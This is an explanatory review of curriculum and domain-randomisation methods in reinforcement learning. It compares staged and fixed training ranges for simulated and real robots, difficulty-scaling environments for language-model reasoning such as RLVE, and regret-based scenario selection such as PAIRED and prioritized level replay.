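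Some parameter values may make the task physically impossible, and α determines how many of these the policy encounters in training. Tiboni and colleagues illustrate this with a cart that must hold its position on a slope of unknown angle. If its motor can push with half the force of gravity on the cart, it can do this on slopes of up to 30 degrees, because sin 30° = 0.5. With angles drawn uniformly in both directions, even a perfect policy would succeed only 50% of the time if the range extended to 60 degrees, and 90% if it extended to about 33. A low α therefore leads to many rollouts on slopes where the cart cannot hold its position, while a high α stops the range from widening far beyond the feasible slopes. In their experiment, the policies learned the whole feasible range at every α tested. On simulated walking and hopping robots, however, α = 0.5 led to better performance across the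 full range than α = 0.9, which kept the training distribution narrow.

In their real-world test, a robot arm had to push a box with a hidden, off-centre weight to within 3 cm of a target. Training varied 17 parameters. Each method produced ten policies, and the researchers ran each one once in each of three physical set-ups.

| Training method | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
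| No randomisation | 15% | 13% |
| Fixed, full range | 0.02% | 0% |
| ADR | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR, which moves towards a given target range | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

None of the ten policies trained on the full range from the start learned anything useful. This supports Akkaya and colleagues' suspicion, at least for the amount of training used here. The staged methods also began with joint friction well below the middle of the range, which made it easier to get the box moving. The table doesn't include a fixed range of moderate width, which a sensible designer would probably try first.

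The differences between the adaptive methods are less certain. DORAEMON succeeded in 18 of 30 real rollouts and LSDR in 14, a gap of about one standard error. The researchers selected each method's best checkpoint by its success across the full simulated range, so strictly speaking only the real rollouts were held out. This selection mattered because DORAEMON's performance fell sharply as its distribution approached the full range, and its best policy came from an intermediate stage.

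A related method, from Damken and Carrasco's *Self-Paced Domain Randomization*, did worse than a fixed range on real hardware. It moves the training distribution as close to a target distribution as possible while keeping the policy's predicted return above a lower bound. If the target is uniform, moving closer to it in this way is the same as increasing the training distribution's entropy. Damken and Carrasco instead used bell-shaped distributions with a fixed centre and a growing spread. The task was to swing up and balance a pendulum attached to a rotating arm, and they ran 20 policies per method five times each on the real device.

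Policies trained on fixed uniform ranges outperformed the self-paced ones. But the fixed method varied all of the simulator's parameters, while the self-paced method varied only gravity and motor resistance, so the result may show that varying more parameters matters more than introducing them gradually. A simpler staged method, which widened the same two parameters whenever the return reached a threshold, did worse than the self-paced one. Damken and Carrasco also found that their reweighted predictions were often far from the policy's actual performance on the new distribution. DORAEMON relies on the same kind of prediction, but for a success rate instead of a return.

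### Terrain levels for walking robots

A designer can often rank terrain by difficulty, even though it has no natural centre from which to widen a range. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) did this for a four-legged robot, using thousands of simulated copies sharing one policy. They laid out tiles 8 metres square, containing flat ground, slopes, rough ground, obstacles and stairs. From the easiest level to the hardest, slopes steepened from 0 to 25 degrees, and steps and obstacles rose from 5 to 20 cm.

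Each copy of the robot has its own level and starts in the centre of a tile with a commanded speed and direction. If it walks off the edge of the tile, it starts its next rollout one level higher. If it covers less than half the distance required by its commanded speed, it drops a level. At 0.3 metres per second, a robot should cover 6 metres in a 20-second rollout. The nearest edge is 4 metres away, so a robot walking straight towards it moves up a level if it gets past 4 metres, moves down if it covers less than 3, and otherwise stays at the same level. A robot that completes the top level returns to a random one, which keeps easier terrain in training and helps prevent forgetting.

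Each decision rests on a single rollout, but a wrong promotion affects only one robot out of thousands, and the next rollout can reverse it. The training distribution is the spread of robots across the levels, and no common gate controls it. After 500 updates, the policy could cross slopes and walk down stairs but still had trouble climbing them. After 1,000, robots had reached the top level on every type of terrain. Training took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and the policy then worked on the real robot.

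This system combined staged and fixed variation. The terrain became harder in response to performance, while ground friction varied between 0.5 and 1.25 from the start and random pushes came every ten seconds. The researchers had to turn off the staging to compare learning settings, because a better policy would have moved on to harder terrain and earned less reward there. They lowered the highest steps and trained on all difficulties at once, which evidently worked well enough on the milder terrain for a useful comparison.

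Promotion and demotion remain in use. *TactileStep* (2026) trains a humanoid robot on a grid of 10 difficulty levels and 20 terrain columns, and moves each simulated robot up or down according to how well it follows its commanded speed. The method's weakness is that a designer has to rank the terrain beforehand, as *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Ranking is easy for stairs of different heights, but much harder when slope, speed, friction and obstacle shape all vary together.

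### Staged and fixed training in recent robots

The most detailed recent comparison, *HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), involves a four-legged robot. It divides the simulator's physics into seven groups: motor strength, mass, pushes, ground contact, inertia, centre of mass and starting position. A program widens one group at a time. To pass, the policy must stay upright for at least 85% of the maximum rollout length on the wider range, follow its commands accurately, and perform nearly as well as before on the previous range. If it passes, the program saves the policy and the new limits. If it fails, the program restores the last saved policy and tries something else, such as a range 40% of the way from the last success to the failure. For example, if the policy succeeds at twice the normal mass but fails at three times, the next attempt is at 2.4 times.

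ADR also retreats after a failure, but it only moves the limit back. The policy keeps the weights it learned in worlds that were too hard for it, whereas HORIZON discards that training. Discarding it seems to matter, because when Bai and colleagues removed the restoring step, the policy could not stay upright reliably on the hard ranges. A policy that trained on the hard ranges from the start did no better. Some ranges that were too wide at first became learnable later. For instance, an attempt to widen motor variation failed at about 4,500 training iterations, but the policy later mastered a substantially wider range.

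However, widening fewer groups sometimes worked better. Bai and colleagues compared staged training on all seven groups with staged training on just four: motor strength, mass, pushes and centre of mass. When all seven groups were shifted beyond realistic values at once, the four-group policy succeeded in 36.8% of rollouts and the seven-group policy in 28.1%, averaged over five training runs each. The seven-group policy was better when only ground contact, inertia or starting position changed, but these were already the easier cases. The researchers think the extra groups left less practice on the difficult combinations.

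The researchers had chosen the four groups using similar tests, so they also checked combinations that had played no part in the choice. The four-group policy was still strongest on the main test and close variants of it, while the seven-group policy was slightly ahead on a few of the others. Entropy alone would not capture this result, because a broader distribution can still give the policy less training where it needs it most.

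Among the other methods on the combined test, one built specifically for adaptation reached 22.7%, and *active* domain randomisation reached 14.7%. Active domain randomisation trains a second program to find parameter values that make the policy behave differently from normal. Bai and colleagues abbreviate it to ADR, but it is not OpenAI's ADR. The researchers trained some methods for longer than others, so the ranking is only approximate.

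They also tested the HORIZON policy on a real robot with locked knees, with legs lengthened by 15 cm, and with iron balls of 3 or 5 kg attached. A policy trained on fixed ranges could not walk forwards on the lengthened legs or balance with its front knees locked. That policy's training had varied mass by only 10% either way, while HORIZON could search between 0.4 and 5 times the normal mass. The hardware test therefore compares broad training with narrow training and cannot show whether the broad range had to be introduced in stages.

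*Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) describes a program that builds training tasks from maps of irregular ground, without a manual ranking, and adjusts them as the policy improves. It raised the success rate by 56.3% over training directly on the terrain. It also beat a handcrafted sequence of tasks by 18.5% on the hardest tasks, and by up to 39.74% when the robot had to approach familiar kinds of obstacle from different directions. If robots always meet a platform head-on during training, the resulting policy may be able to climb it only from that direction.

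Other recent work compares staged methods with each other. In *FCTS*, Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026) record where and how a simulated robot fails and use these records to generate the next terrains. On a medium-difficulty course built from scans of construction sites, their policy succeeded 85.8% of the time, against 28.4% for the best competing method. On a hard course, the rates were 44.7% and 14.9%. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) reports differences of only 0.16 to 1.38 percentage points between its method and one based on learning progress, on rough terrain where both succeeded more than 90% of the time. The choice of staging rule probably matters little when the test resembles the training terrain and the policy is already good at it, but a better choice of scenarios can help much more on irregular sites.

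Some systems use a gate only to decide when to begin widening. In *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot that relies on cameras must first reach a set success rate without randomisation. The variation in lighting, viewpoint and physics then grows on a fixed schedule, with 1 − λᵀ of the full range in use after T episodes. If λ were 0.99, half the range would be in use after 69 episodes and 90% after 229, whether or not the policy was keeping up. The gate therefore protects only the beginning of training, when wide variation is most likely to make learning collapse.

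Even a policy trained over a widening range of several conditions performs worse as real ground differs more from its training terrain. *TransCurriculum* (2026) varied commands, terrain and physics together during training, then ran the policy on a small four-legged robot without further adjustment. The robot reached 4.1 metres per second on carpet with a 90% success rate, 1.8 on grass with 70%, and 1.5 on broken rocks with 50%. On tile it was slower than on carpet, at 3.1 metres per second, but never failed.

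## Raising problem difficulty when training language models

Most datasets for training language models are fixed lists of problems, whereas a program can widen a simulator's friction range by any amount. Once a model can solve everything on the list, it has nothing harder to practise on. RLVE, which Zeng and colleagues released in November 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the list with programs that generate harder problems as the model improves. Its results favour staged expansion. A controlled study from March 2026 found no consistent benefit from training in easy-to-hard order, but the two studies tested different things and their results are compatible.

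### How RLVE raises the difficulty

Each of Zeng and colleagues' 400 environments pairs a problem generator with an answer checker. Checking is often easier than solving. In the integration environment, the generator makes up a function and shows the model only its derivative. The checker differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the given derivative, so it never has to integrate. The Sudoku generator likewise starts from a completed grid and hides some cells.

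In the sorting environment, an array at level d has roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, which is three at level 0, about eight at level 10 and about thirty at level 24. An answer of the right length earns (x/N)¹⁰, where N is the length of the array and x is the number of entries in the right place. An otherwise correct answer with two of ten numbers swapped therefore earns 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Because of this partial credit, answers in a group that are all wrong can have different rewards, so the group can still contribute to the gradient. The competence gate counts each answer only as right or wrong.

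Suppose the current range is levels 0 to 2. The program picks a level at random for each problem, so about a third of the problems come from level 2, and the model attempts each problem 16 times. Only attempts at level 2 count towards the test for raising the range. Once there are at least 128 of them, the program calculates the success rate. If 118 of 128 are correct, the rate is 92%, which is above the 90% threshold, so the top of the range rises to level 3 and the counts return to zero. If the next test, now at level 3, gives 110 correct answers out of 128, the rate is only 86%, so the range stays at 0 to 3 and the counts reset again. If the following test gives 120 correct answers, or 94%, the top rises to level 4. A range of 0 to 4 would have five levels, one more than the default maximum, so the program drops level 0 and continues with levels 1 to 4. After that, each time the top rises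 by a level, the program also drops the lowest level.

Each environment has its own difficulty range and counts, because level 5 in sorting isn't comparable to level 5 in Sudoku. Tests are therefore infrequent when there are many environments. Each training step generates at least 384 problems. Spread over 256 environments with four levels each, that is about one top-level problem per environment every three steps, so collecting the eight problems required for a test takes about 20 steps.

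Eight problems are also a small sample, so a model that isn't ready can pass by luck. The range can't move back down afterwards. The 2026 survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* contrasts this rule with Xu and colleagues' SCALER controller, which can also lower the difficulty.

### Adaptive and fixed ranges

To test whether adapting the difficulty range helps, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base separately on sorting and on multiplication. For each task, they compared RLVE with three fixed ranges (levels 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100). They then tested the models on new problems from the same task, at levels 0–19, and on 2,500 problems from the 50 held-out environments.

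When trained on levels 0–1, the model mastered both levels, the share of problems that gave any learning signal fell to zero, and learning stopped. The two wider ranges always contained some useful problems, but a much smaller share than RLVE maintained. RLVE performed best overall. The 0–20 range came closest on the trained task, where RLVE did about as well or better. That range matches the test almost exactly, which in practice requires knowing the test beforehand.

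Of the three fixed ranges, only 0–20 is one that a sensible designer might have chosen, so the other two are weak baselines. Someone who wanted a model to sort twenty numbers wouldn't train it only on arrays of three. At the other extreme, the length formula gives about 350 numbers at level 50 and 41,000 at level 100, but the model's answers were limited to 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text). If the formula holds at those levels, the model could not have written out the answers to the hardest problems.

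One could perhaps tune a fixed difficulty range by hand for one environment, but hardly for hundreds. Zeng and colleagues therefore used RLVE to train four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 training steps, the top difficulty level ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. They then trained the same four models with a fixed range of 0–20 in every environment, which covers every level RLVE had reached. Every model did better on the held-out environments when trained with RLVE.

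In the fixed range, 38% of problems are at levels 13 to 20, which no environment reached under RLVE. In an environment where the model never got past level 0, 95% of problems are above that level. The program replaces groups that give no signal, so unsuitable problems mainly increase the number of rollouts needed for each update.

This is good evidence against using one wide range for every environment, but weaker evidence that the difficulty has to rise gradually. To test that, the researchers could have trained a new model with each environment fixed from the start at the levels it had reached under RLVE, as OpenAI did with the ranges for its robot hand. The test may also have favoured RLVE for reasons unrelated to the order of training. The held-out problems were at levels 0 to 4, and most of RLVE's training was at fairly low levels, whereas only 24% of the fixed range is at levels 0 to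 4.

### Adding new kinds of problem

Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of environments, using RLVE to train the same four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of them. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones. The single environment was multiplication. The set of four added division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 added logic, graph and geometry problems, among others. Accuracy on the 50 held-out environments rose with each increase, for all four models.

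The training set-up was otherwise identical, so a model trained on 256 environments saw far fewer problems of each kind than one trained on four. Multiplication alone can supply an unlimited number of problems, but training on more of them improved performance on unfamiliar tasks less than training on a few problems of many other kinds. Xu and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because longer arrays and larger graphs still follow the same templates and lead to the same kinds of mistake, so a model can run out of new things to learn from an environment even as its problems get harder.

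The researchers chose the held-out environments at random, so some have close relatives in the training set. For instance, CountdownClose was held out while CountdownEqual was among the 256 training environments, and the same happened with MinimumSpanningTree and MinimumSpanningTreeCounting. Neither of these relatives was in the set of 16, so some of the gain from the last increase may come from practice on very similar tasks. The researchers also used only one sequence of sets, which makes it hard to separate the effect of having more environments from the effect of which ones were added.

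Writing environments by hand is slow. Zeng and colleagues tried having language models do it, but the models often produced ambiguous questions or unreliable checkers. Xu and colleagues automated more of the process by starting from programming-competition problems, which already have reference solutions. A language model writes a program that generates inputs of a chosen size. The program is kept only if several independent solutions agree on the answers, and if repeated runs at the same size give sufficiently varied answers, so that a model can't score well by guessing the same thing each time. They obtained 2,739 environments from 4,973 suitable problems. Their method, SCALER, trains on 64 environments at a time and replaces those that no longer help, so it adds new kinds of problem as well as harder ones.

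In the best-known RLVE result, Zeng and colleagues raised a model's average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logical reasoning by 3.37 percentage points. The model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had already trained for over 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems and was no longer improving much. They trained it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 more hours. Another group had continued the original training for 3,600 hours and gained only 0.49 points.

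RLVE made better use of the extra computing time, but this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from staging. One model trained on problems from 400 new environments, while the other continued with a dataset that it had largely exhausted. Fresh problems at a fixed difficulty might have produced much of the same gain. Testing this would have required a third model, trained on the same 400 environments with fixed difficulty ranges and tested on the same six benchmarks. The comparison on 256 environments is similar, but its test problems came from the researchers' own held-out environments rather than those benchmarks.

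Another comparison used OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had no previous reinforcement learning for reasoning. With the same training set-up, the model trained with RLVE scored about 2 points higher than the one trained on DeepMath-103K, a dataset of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. This comparison avoids the problem of an exhausted dataset, but the two runs still differ in both the kinds of problem and the use of staging.

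### A test of easy-to-hard order

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, held the kinds of problem fixed and varied the schedule. They used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters, and three kinds of artificial problem. Each kind has a natural measure of difficulty:

| Problem | Measure of difficulty | Training levels | Harder test levels |
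|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of comparisons between people's possessions | Reasoning steps | 1–5 | 6–18 |
| Sum of everyone's possessions | Quantities to add | 2–10 | 11–19 |
| Knights and knaves (who is lying?) | Characters | 3–6 | 7–10 |

In a chain problem, each step needs the result of an earlier one. For example, one person has 20 litres of milk, 16 more than a second person, a third has 19 more than the second, and so on. If easy problems teach a model the general rule for combining steps, training in easy-to-hard order should help it solve longer chains than any in training.

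The researchers compared five schedules. The standard schedule drew problems at random from all the training levels. Two others trained on one level at a time, either from easy to hard or from hard to easy. The remaining two started at one end of the range and added levels without removing any. All five used the same number of gradient updates. On the chain problems, each model trained for 12 rounds of 4,096 problems. The one-level-at-a-time schedule spent two rounds on each level and then two more on the hardest, moving on whether or not the model had mastered the current level.

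The table below shows accuracy on the hardest test problems, after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

| Test problems and model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 11 or more steps: Llama 3.2 1B | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Sums of 16 or more quantities: Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
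| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Training often helped a great deal, but the order of the problems made almost no difference. The seven differences between the last two columns average zero. The easy-to-hard schedule did no better on average even though it included more practice at the hardest training level. On the chains, 33% of its problems were at that level, compared with 20% in random order.

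Mordig and colleagues found the same pattern with the other schedules and when they trained models to imitate worked solutions. Imitation sometimes reduced accuracy on the harder problems to below its level before training, whatever order the problems came in. The schedule also barely affected the length of the models' answers, which suggests that it did not change how much reasoning they did.

The study could have missed a small effect. With 128 test problems at each level, the difference between two models on chains of 11 or more steps has a standard error of about 2 points, not including variation between training runs. But an advantage of 10 points, which would matter in practice, should have been obvious. Because the number of updates was fixed, the study mainly compares final accuracy, and a schedule that reached the same accuracy sooner would not stand out. Faster learning is the benefit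 that the robot experiments support best.

### Why the results differ

Mordig and colleagues note that they did not test schedules that respond to the model's performance. This could matter because their fixed schedule wasted some of the training. Llama 3.2 1B could solve 95% of one-step chains before training, yet the easy-to-hard schedule devoted a sixth of its problems to them. A rule that raised the difficulty once accuracy reached 90% would have moved on almost immediately. Qwen3 1.7B started with at least 97% accuracy on all five training levels, so the same rule would soon have taken it past level 5.

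A gated method would then have had to stop or add chains of six steps. RLVE would add them, and this difference probably matters more than the gate itself. No training schedule in the study by Mordig and colleagues included chains of more than five steps, so the test measured whether models could extend what they had learned to longer chains. RLVE raises that limit, so if it had produced better results on chains of ten steps, the reason might have been that the model had practised on them. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that staging helps a model generalise beyond its training distribution.

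Whether a model can learn from a random mixture also depends on how much of the mixture it can already solve. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B solved 59% of the sums with two to six quantities. It could learn from those at first and from the longer sums later, without anyone controlling the order. The sums with seven to ten quantities alone would seem to require a gradual start, because the model initially solved only 4% to 10% of them and many groups of attempts would contain no correct answer. After training on the full mixture in random order, it solved 94% of sums with ten quantities, the same percentage as after the easy-to-hard schedule.

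In sorting, most problems in a 0–100 range remain far too hard throughout training, so a random mixture wastes most of its rollouts. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of a 0–20 range in environments where the model never gets past the first few levels. This would explain why a fixed range did worse than RLVE while a random order did as well as a timetable. If so, staging would help most when the fixed range contains many problems the model can't learn to solve within the available training time.

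Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, tested a combination missing from both studies: a fixed set of problems with a selection rule that responds to the model. A second, smaller language model, the curator, chooses problems from a set of 12,000 or 30,000. After each update, the program estimates how much the main model has improved on every problem it has just practised:

u = E[(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) × A(y)]

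Here y is an attempt by the old model, the fraction is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one, and A is the attempt's reward minus the old model's average reward. Suppose the old model solved a problem half of the time, so A is +0.5 for correct attempts and −0.5 for wrong ones. If the update makes each correct attempt 20% more probable and each wrong one 20% less probable, u is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%. The curator learns to choose problems with high u.

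The estimate measures improvement only on the practised problem. Teaching a widely useful skill does not raise a problem's estimate, so any benefit to generalisation is indirect.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B for 100 steps and compared their method with uniform random selection and two other adaptive methods, SEC and PCL. SEC chooses between groups of problems that people sorted beforehand, and PCL prioritises problems with a predicted success rate near 50%. The figures are percentages on held-out test sets.

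| Test | Before training | Random | SEC | PCL | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 0 | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 0 | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 0 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 61.8 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 3.3 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

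Actor-Curator scored 17 points higher than random selection on Countdown and nearly 10 points higher on ARC-1D, where the model started at zero on both. On a harder selection of the ARC-1D puzzles, the gain was 11.5 points, from 19.5 to 31.0. On MATH500, where the model was already fairly good, random selection scored 2 points higher. These results fit the idea that choosing problems carefully helps most when many of them are too hard for the model, although the model also started at zero on Zebra and the gain there was only 2.5 points. A starting score of zero may partly reflect answers in the wrong format.

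These scores call for some caution because Gu and colleagues tested every ten steps and reported the highest result, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. The 2024 AIME also has only 30 problems, so the gain there is just two more correct answers. The curator made each training step about 9% slower, although the model often needed far fewer steps to reach a given score.

Actor-Curator moved gradually from easier to harder problems without being given that order. An easy-to-hard order can therefore be a by-product of choosing useful problems rather than the reason the choice helps. The schedules of Mordig and colleagues imposed the order without checking whether a problem was useful to the model at the time.

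The two main studies also define "out of distribution" differently. Mordig and colleagues used harder versions of familiar problems, while Zeng and colleagues used unfamiliar kinds of problem at fairly low levels. A model could learn general habits, such as checking its work, that help with new puzzles but don't keep it accurate over 18 steps of arithmetic. More environments can therefore help even if their order doesn't, and Mordig and colleagues recommend more varied training data over better sequencing.

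Experiments that change the order and the variety of problems at the same time are hard to interpret. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), one small model trained for 40 steps on problems in ordinary language, while another trained for 20 steps on problems in Python code and then 20 on problems in ordinary language. The second model was sometimes slightly worse on the subject it had trained on but generally better on a different one, such as physics after training on mathematics. Learning the procedure in code first may have helped, but seeing it in two forms could have had the same effect in any order. Training another model on a random mixture of code and ordinary language would have separated these explanations.

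### Theory of self-chosen problems

Recent theory supports adaptive selection under strong assumptions. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses *autocurriculum*, in which a model's own results determine which problems it trains on next. The analysis starts with a reference model that finds the correct reasoning for each problem with a probability of at least 1/C. If C is 1,000, the model needs about 1,000 attempts on average to solve the hardest problems.

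Without a curriculum, the program searches for a correct solution to every training problem. To get the final error rate down to ε, it needs about m/ε problems, where m measures how complex the class of possible models is. The total number of attempts is therefore about

m × C / ε

Their method first trains a model to about 75% accuracy on a small set of problems. A checker then finds problems that this model gets wrong, and the next model trains mainly on those. After several rounds, the answer to a new problem is the one that the largest number of models give. Each round needs solutions to only about m problems, so the expensive search happens far less often. Most of the remaining work is running the existing models to find out where they fail, which takes about m/ε attempts. The total falls to about

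m × C + m / ε

With m = 100, C = 1,000 and ε = 1%, this is 110,000 attempts instead of 10 million. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they illustrate how the number of attempts grows but don't estimate the savings in a real training run.

The proof assumes that the class contains a model that is always right, that the checker makes no mistakes, that each problem has only one correct answer and that the models are deterministic. It covers only the accuracy of the final answer, not the reasoning. The method produces a group of models that vote, whereas RLVE and GRPO continuously update one policy.

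The method keeps returning to problems that the current models get wrong, whatever their difficulty, so it does not require an easy-to-hard order. The test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems, so Rajaraman and colleagues give a reason to expect more efficient training but not better performance outside that distribution. Their method also drops problems that the reference model almost never solves, where staged expansion is supposed to be most useful.

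*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds long problems out of short ones. It considers computations with T steps, such as keeping a running total, in which a fixed rule determines each new state from the previous state and the next input. The current state contains everything needed to continue, so any section of a long computation is also a complete short problem.

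A reference model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps correctly with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so it needs about three attempts. For 100 steps, it needs about 38,000. Most of these attempts can be avoided by first training the model on blocks of ten steps until it rarely makes a mistake, then joining the blocks together. If each block is now right 99.9% of the time, ten in a row are right 99% of the time. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for this kind of computation, a method based on this idea requires the reference model to solve only the short blocks. The main argument for staged expansion is that success on short problems makes long ones feasible.

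The models trained by Mordig and colleagues behaved as if the rule became less reliable in longer problems, even though their chain problems seem to suit this theory, since each step builds on an earlier result. After training in random order, Llama 3.2 1B solved 90% of five-step chains, which corresponds to about 98% reliability per step. At that rate it would have solved 81% of ten-step chains and about 74% of chains of 11 to 18 steps, but it solved only 60% and 27%. The easy-to-hard schedule, which trained on short chains first, led to nearly the same decline. A program that joins blocks can pass the result of one block to the next as a fresh problem, whereas these models had to work through the whole chain in a single answer.

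## Choosing new scenarios by regret or learnability

A program can make some tasks harder by raising one number, such as the length of an array to sort or the height of a step to climb. But the number of walls in a maze is a poor guide to its difficulty, because an extra wall may lengthen the route to the exit, leave it unchanged or block it completely. When a designer cannot order scenarios from easy to hard, a program can instead choose them according to how the current policy performs on them.

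Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this problem *unsupervised environment design* in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The designer specifies only what can vary, such as the positions of the walls, and the program decides which settings to train on as the policy improves. The best-known methods for this, PAIRED, prioritized level replay and ACCEL, all train on scenarios with high regret. They have no competence gate. A scenario drops out of training when its estimated regret falls, and others replace it.

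### What each score would select

The regret of a policy π in a scenario s is

regret(π, s) = V*(s) − V(π, s)

where V*(s) is the best achievable return and V(π, s) is the policy's average return. Suppose that reaching the exit of a maze earns 1 and failing earns 0, so that the average return equals the success rate p. Three mazes would then get these scores:

| Maze | Return (p) | Best possible return | Regret | Learnability, p(1−p) |
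|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No route to the exit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that looks for low returns would choose the maze with no route, where there is nothing to learn. Dennis and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an adversary to minimise a simulated hopping robot's return by pushing on its joints. Once the adversary reached full strength, it drove the return to zero and kept it there. Selecting by regret or learnability would instead pick the maze that the policy solves half the time.

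A maze with a route that the policy has never found has a regret of 1, the highest of any maze, but a learnability of 0. The policy has the most to gain there but no successful rollout to learn from. The program also can't calculate this regret without knowing that a route exists. A route-finding algorithm could check this for a maze, but most tasks have no equivalent.

The theoretical argument for regret concerns the worst case. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the program choosing scenarios can do better by changing alone, the policy's largest regret in any scenario is as small as possible. If success always earns clearly more than failure, and a single policy could solve every solvable scenario, the equilibrium policy solves them all. However, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

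### PAIRED

PAIRED estimates regret by training a second policy for comparison. The policy that the researchers want to train is the *protagonist*, the comparison policy is the *antagonist*, and a third network designs the scenarios:

1. The designer places the start, the exit and then the walls, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
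4. The designer and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

If the antagonist reaches the exit at least once and the protagonist succeeds in two of eight attempts, the estimate is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A maze with no route gives 0, so the designer gains nothing by building one.

Maximising regret also favours starting with easy mazes if faster solutions get more reward. Suppose the antagonist scores 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one, and the protagonist fails in both. The short maze then has the higher estimated regret. Once the protagonist can solve it, the designer needs a harder maze to keep regret high, so the mazes can progress from easy to hard without anyone defining difficulty.

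However, the estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. A maze that neither policy can solve scores 0, even if it has a route. The designer can also exploit differences between the two policies that have little to do with difficulty. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found this in a car-racing game, where PAIRED's tracks became simpler over time because they happened to suit the antagonist. The protagonist ended up driving badly even on simple tracks. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, improved PAIRED. Among other changes, they gave all three networks a larger bonus for varying their choices. They reported performance comparable to that of methods without a designer network.

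### Prioritized level replay

Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates scenarios at random and keeps the most useful ones in a buffer. Jiang and colleagues developed a version called robust PLR, which repeats the following steps:

1. The program decides at random whether to try a new scenario or replay an old one.
2. If it tries a new one, the policy attempts it but does not learn from the attempt. The program estimates the regret and adds the scenario to the buffer if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring one there.
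3. If it replays an old one, the policy trains on a scenario from the buffer, and the program updates its score.

A score goes out of date as the policy changes, so the program also favours scenarios it hasn't replayed recently. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of choosing scenario i as

Pᵢ = (1 − ρ) × (score share)ᵢ + ρ × (age share)ᵢ

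where ρ sets the weight given to age. The score share often depends on rank, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In a buffer of three scenarios, the score shares would be 55%, 27% and 18%. If the program last tried them 1, 2 and 7 rollouts ago, their age shares are 10%, 20% and 70%. With ρ = 0.3, the final probabilities are 41%, 25% and 34%, so the lowest-scoring scenario gets more practice than the middle one because its score is the oldest.

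Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for not training on the new scenarios. They show that if a fraction f of training uses high-regret scenarios and the rest uses random ones, the policy's worst-case regret at equilibrium is within 2R(1 − f) of the best possible, where R is the range of possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and f = 0.5, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. When all training uses high-regret scenarios, the worst-case regret at equilibrium is the best possible.

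The change also helped in practice. Jiang and colleagues trained car-racing policies on randomly generated tracks and tested them on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which were too complex for the track generator to produce. Robust PLR did better than ordinary PLR despite making only half as many updates to the policy.

PLR has no antagonist, so it estimates regret from the policy's own results. During training, a network usually learns to predict the future return V(oₜ) from each observation oₜ. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) compares these predictions with the highest return R_max that the policy has ever achieved in the scenario:

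MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

*Positive value loss* instead measures by how much, on average, things go better than predicted, counting anything worse than predicted as zero. At each step, the surprise δₜ is the reward received plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction. The score is

(1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ)

where γ is the discount factor and λ controls how much later surprises count.

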